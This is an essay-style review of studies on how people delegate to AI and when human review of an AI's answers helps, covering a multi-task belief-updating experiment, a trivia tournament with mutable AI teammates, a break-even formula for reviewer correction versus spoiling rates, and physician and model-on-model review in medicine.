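People often decide whether to use a language model before they see its answer, and the same model may be much more accurate on some tasks than on others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Each task had ten problems, and participants could answer each one themselves or let a simulated AI do it. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, and participants learned the right answer after each problem.

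Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task expected it to be about three points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Good performance on one task is some evidence of a capable system, although in this experiment it would have misled people who went from the picture task to the grammar task.

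Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated this ideal change from participants' own predictions of how one right or wrong answer would affect their estimate, so random error in those predictions would make people seem to learn more slowly than they did. People handed more problems to the AI when they thought it was accurate and fewer when they were confident in themselves, much as operators did in Lee and Moray's plant.

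*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams had up to three people and two AI agents. In one part of the game, an AI could answer for its team unless the players muted it. One team muted its AI after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI than the researchers estimated they would have by leaving it on. They gained 79% of what perfect muting would have earned. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had already lost points.

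In the other part, players agreed on an answer, saw two AI suggestions and then gave a final answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI suggestion on every question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The AI was stronger than the players, but the players and AI together did better than the AI alone, contrary to the average pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The organizers had chosen questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which made a gain from working together more likely. Players had no answer, or little confidence in one, about half the time, so they often lost nothing by accepting a suggestion. Experts may also recognize an answer they couldn't recall, but it is much harder to recognize a correct prediction of someone's income.

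Players abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. But when one AI supported their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed to switch in 64.5% of cases. The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements. Players also tended to favour explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, though coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right.

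### What a reviewer adds to an accurate model

If a model is better than its user, the practical question may be whether a person should review its answers at all. Let *r* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, which means that

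*c* / *s* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

| Model's accuracy | Review helps if the correction rate exceeds the spoiling rate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions. They would have done better by copying the model, which was right in 87.5%. Their final answers were right on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and wrong on 10% of those it got right. At those rates, physician review would improve accuracy only if the model were less than about 76% accurate. A version of the system built on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 93% on a larger set of such questions. Physician review at the same rates would lower that to about 86%.

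The rates would probably change, since people tend to accept more of a reliable aid's advice, both right and wrong. These physicians also answered before seeing the model's answer, so they may have kept their own opinions more often than someone whose only job was to look for mistakes.

Accuracy also weights every error equally. Suppose a 99% accurate model handles 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 97.5%. But if each corrected error would have done ten times as much harm as each new one, the review prevents two and a half times as much harm as it causes.

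Most trials also give the doctor and the model the same information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, a doctor can examine the patient and may notice something that nobody typed into the system, which is one of the best reasons for having a doctor review the model's advice. Trials with written cases may therefore underestimate what doctors contribute.

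Evidence from real consultations is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot, but it is equally consistent with the physicians ignoring the chatbot or reaching the same conclusions as it did.

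Wu and colleagues had language models check each other's medical recommendations. This reduced potential harm when a strong model did the final check, and it worked better with models from different companies than with one company's model reviewing itself. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a human reviewer should compare human review with review by a second model, as well as with no review.

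A hospital could also have people review only some cases, much as the Swedish programme reserved its second radiologist for high-risk scans. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, although that association may have other causes. The hospital would need a way to pick out the cases the model is likely to get wrong, and the model's stated confidence may be a poor guide. The hospital would also need to check a random sample of the remaining cases to notice any fall in the model's accuracy.
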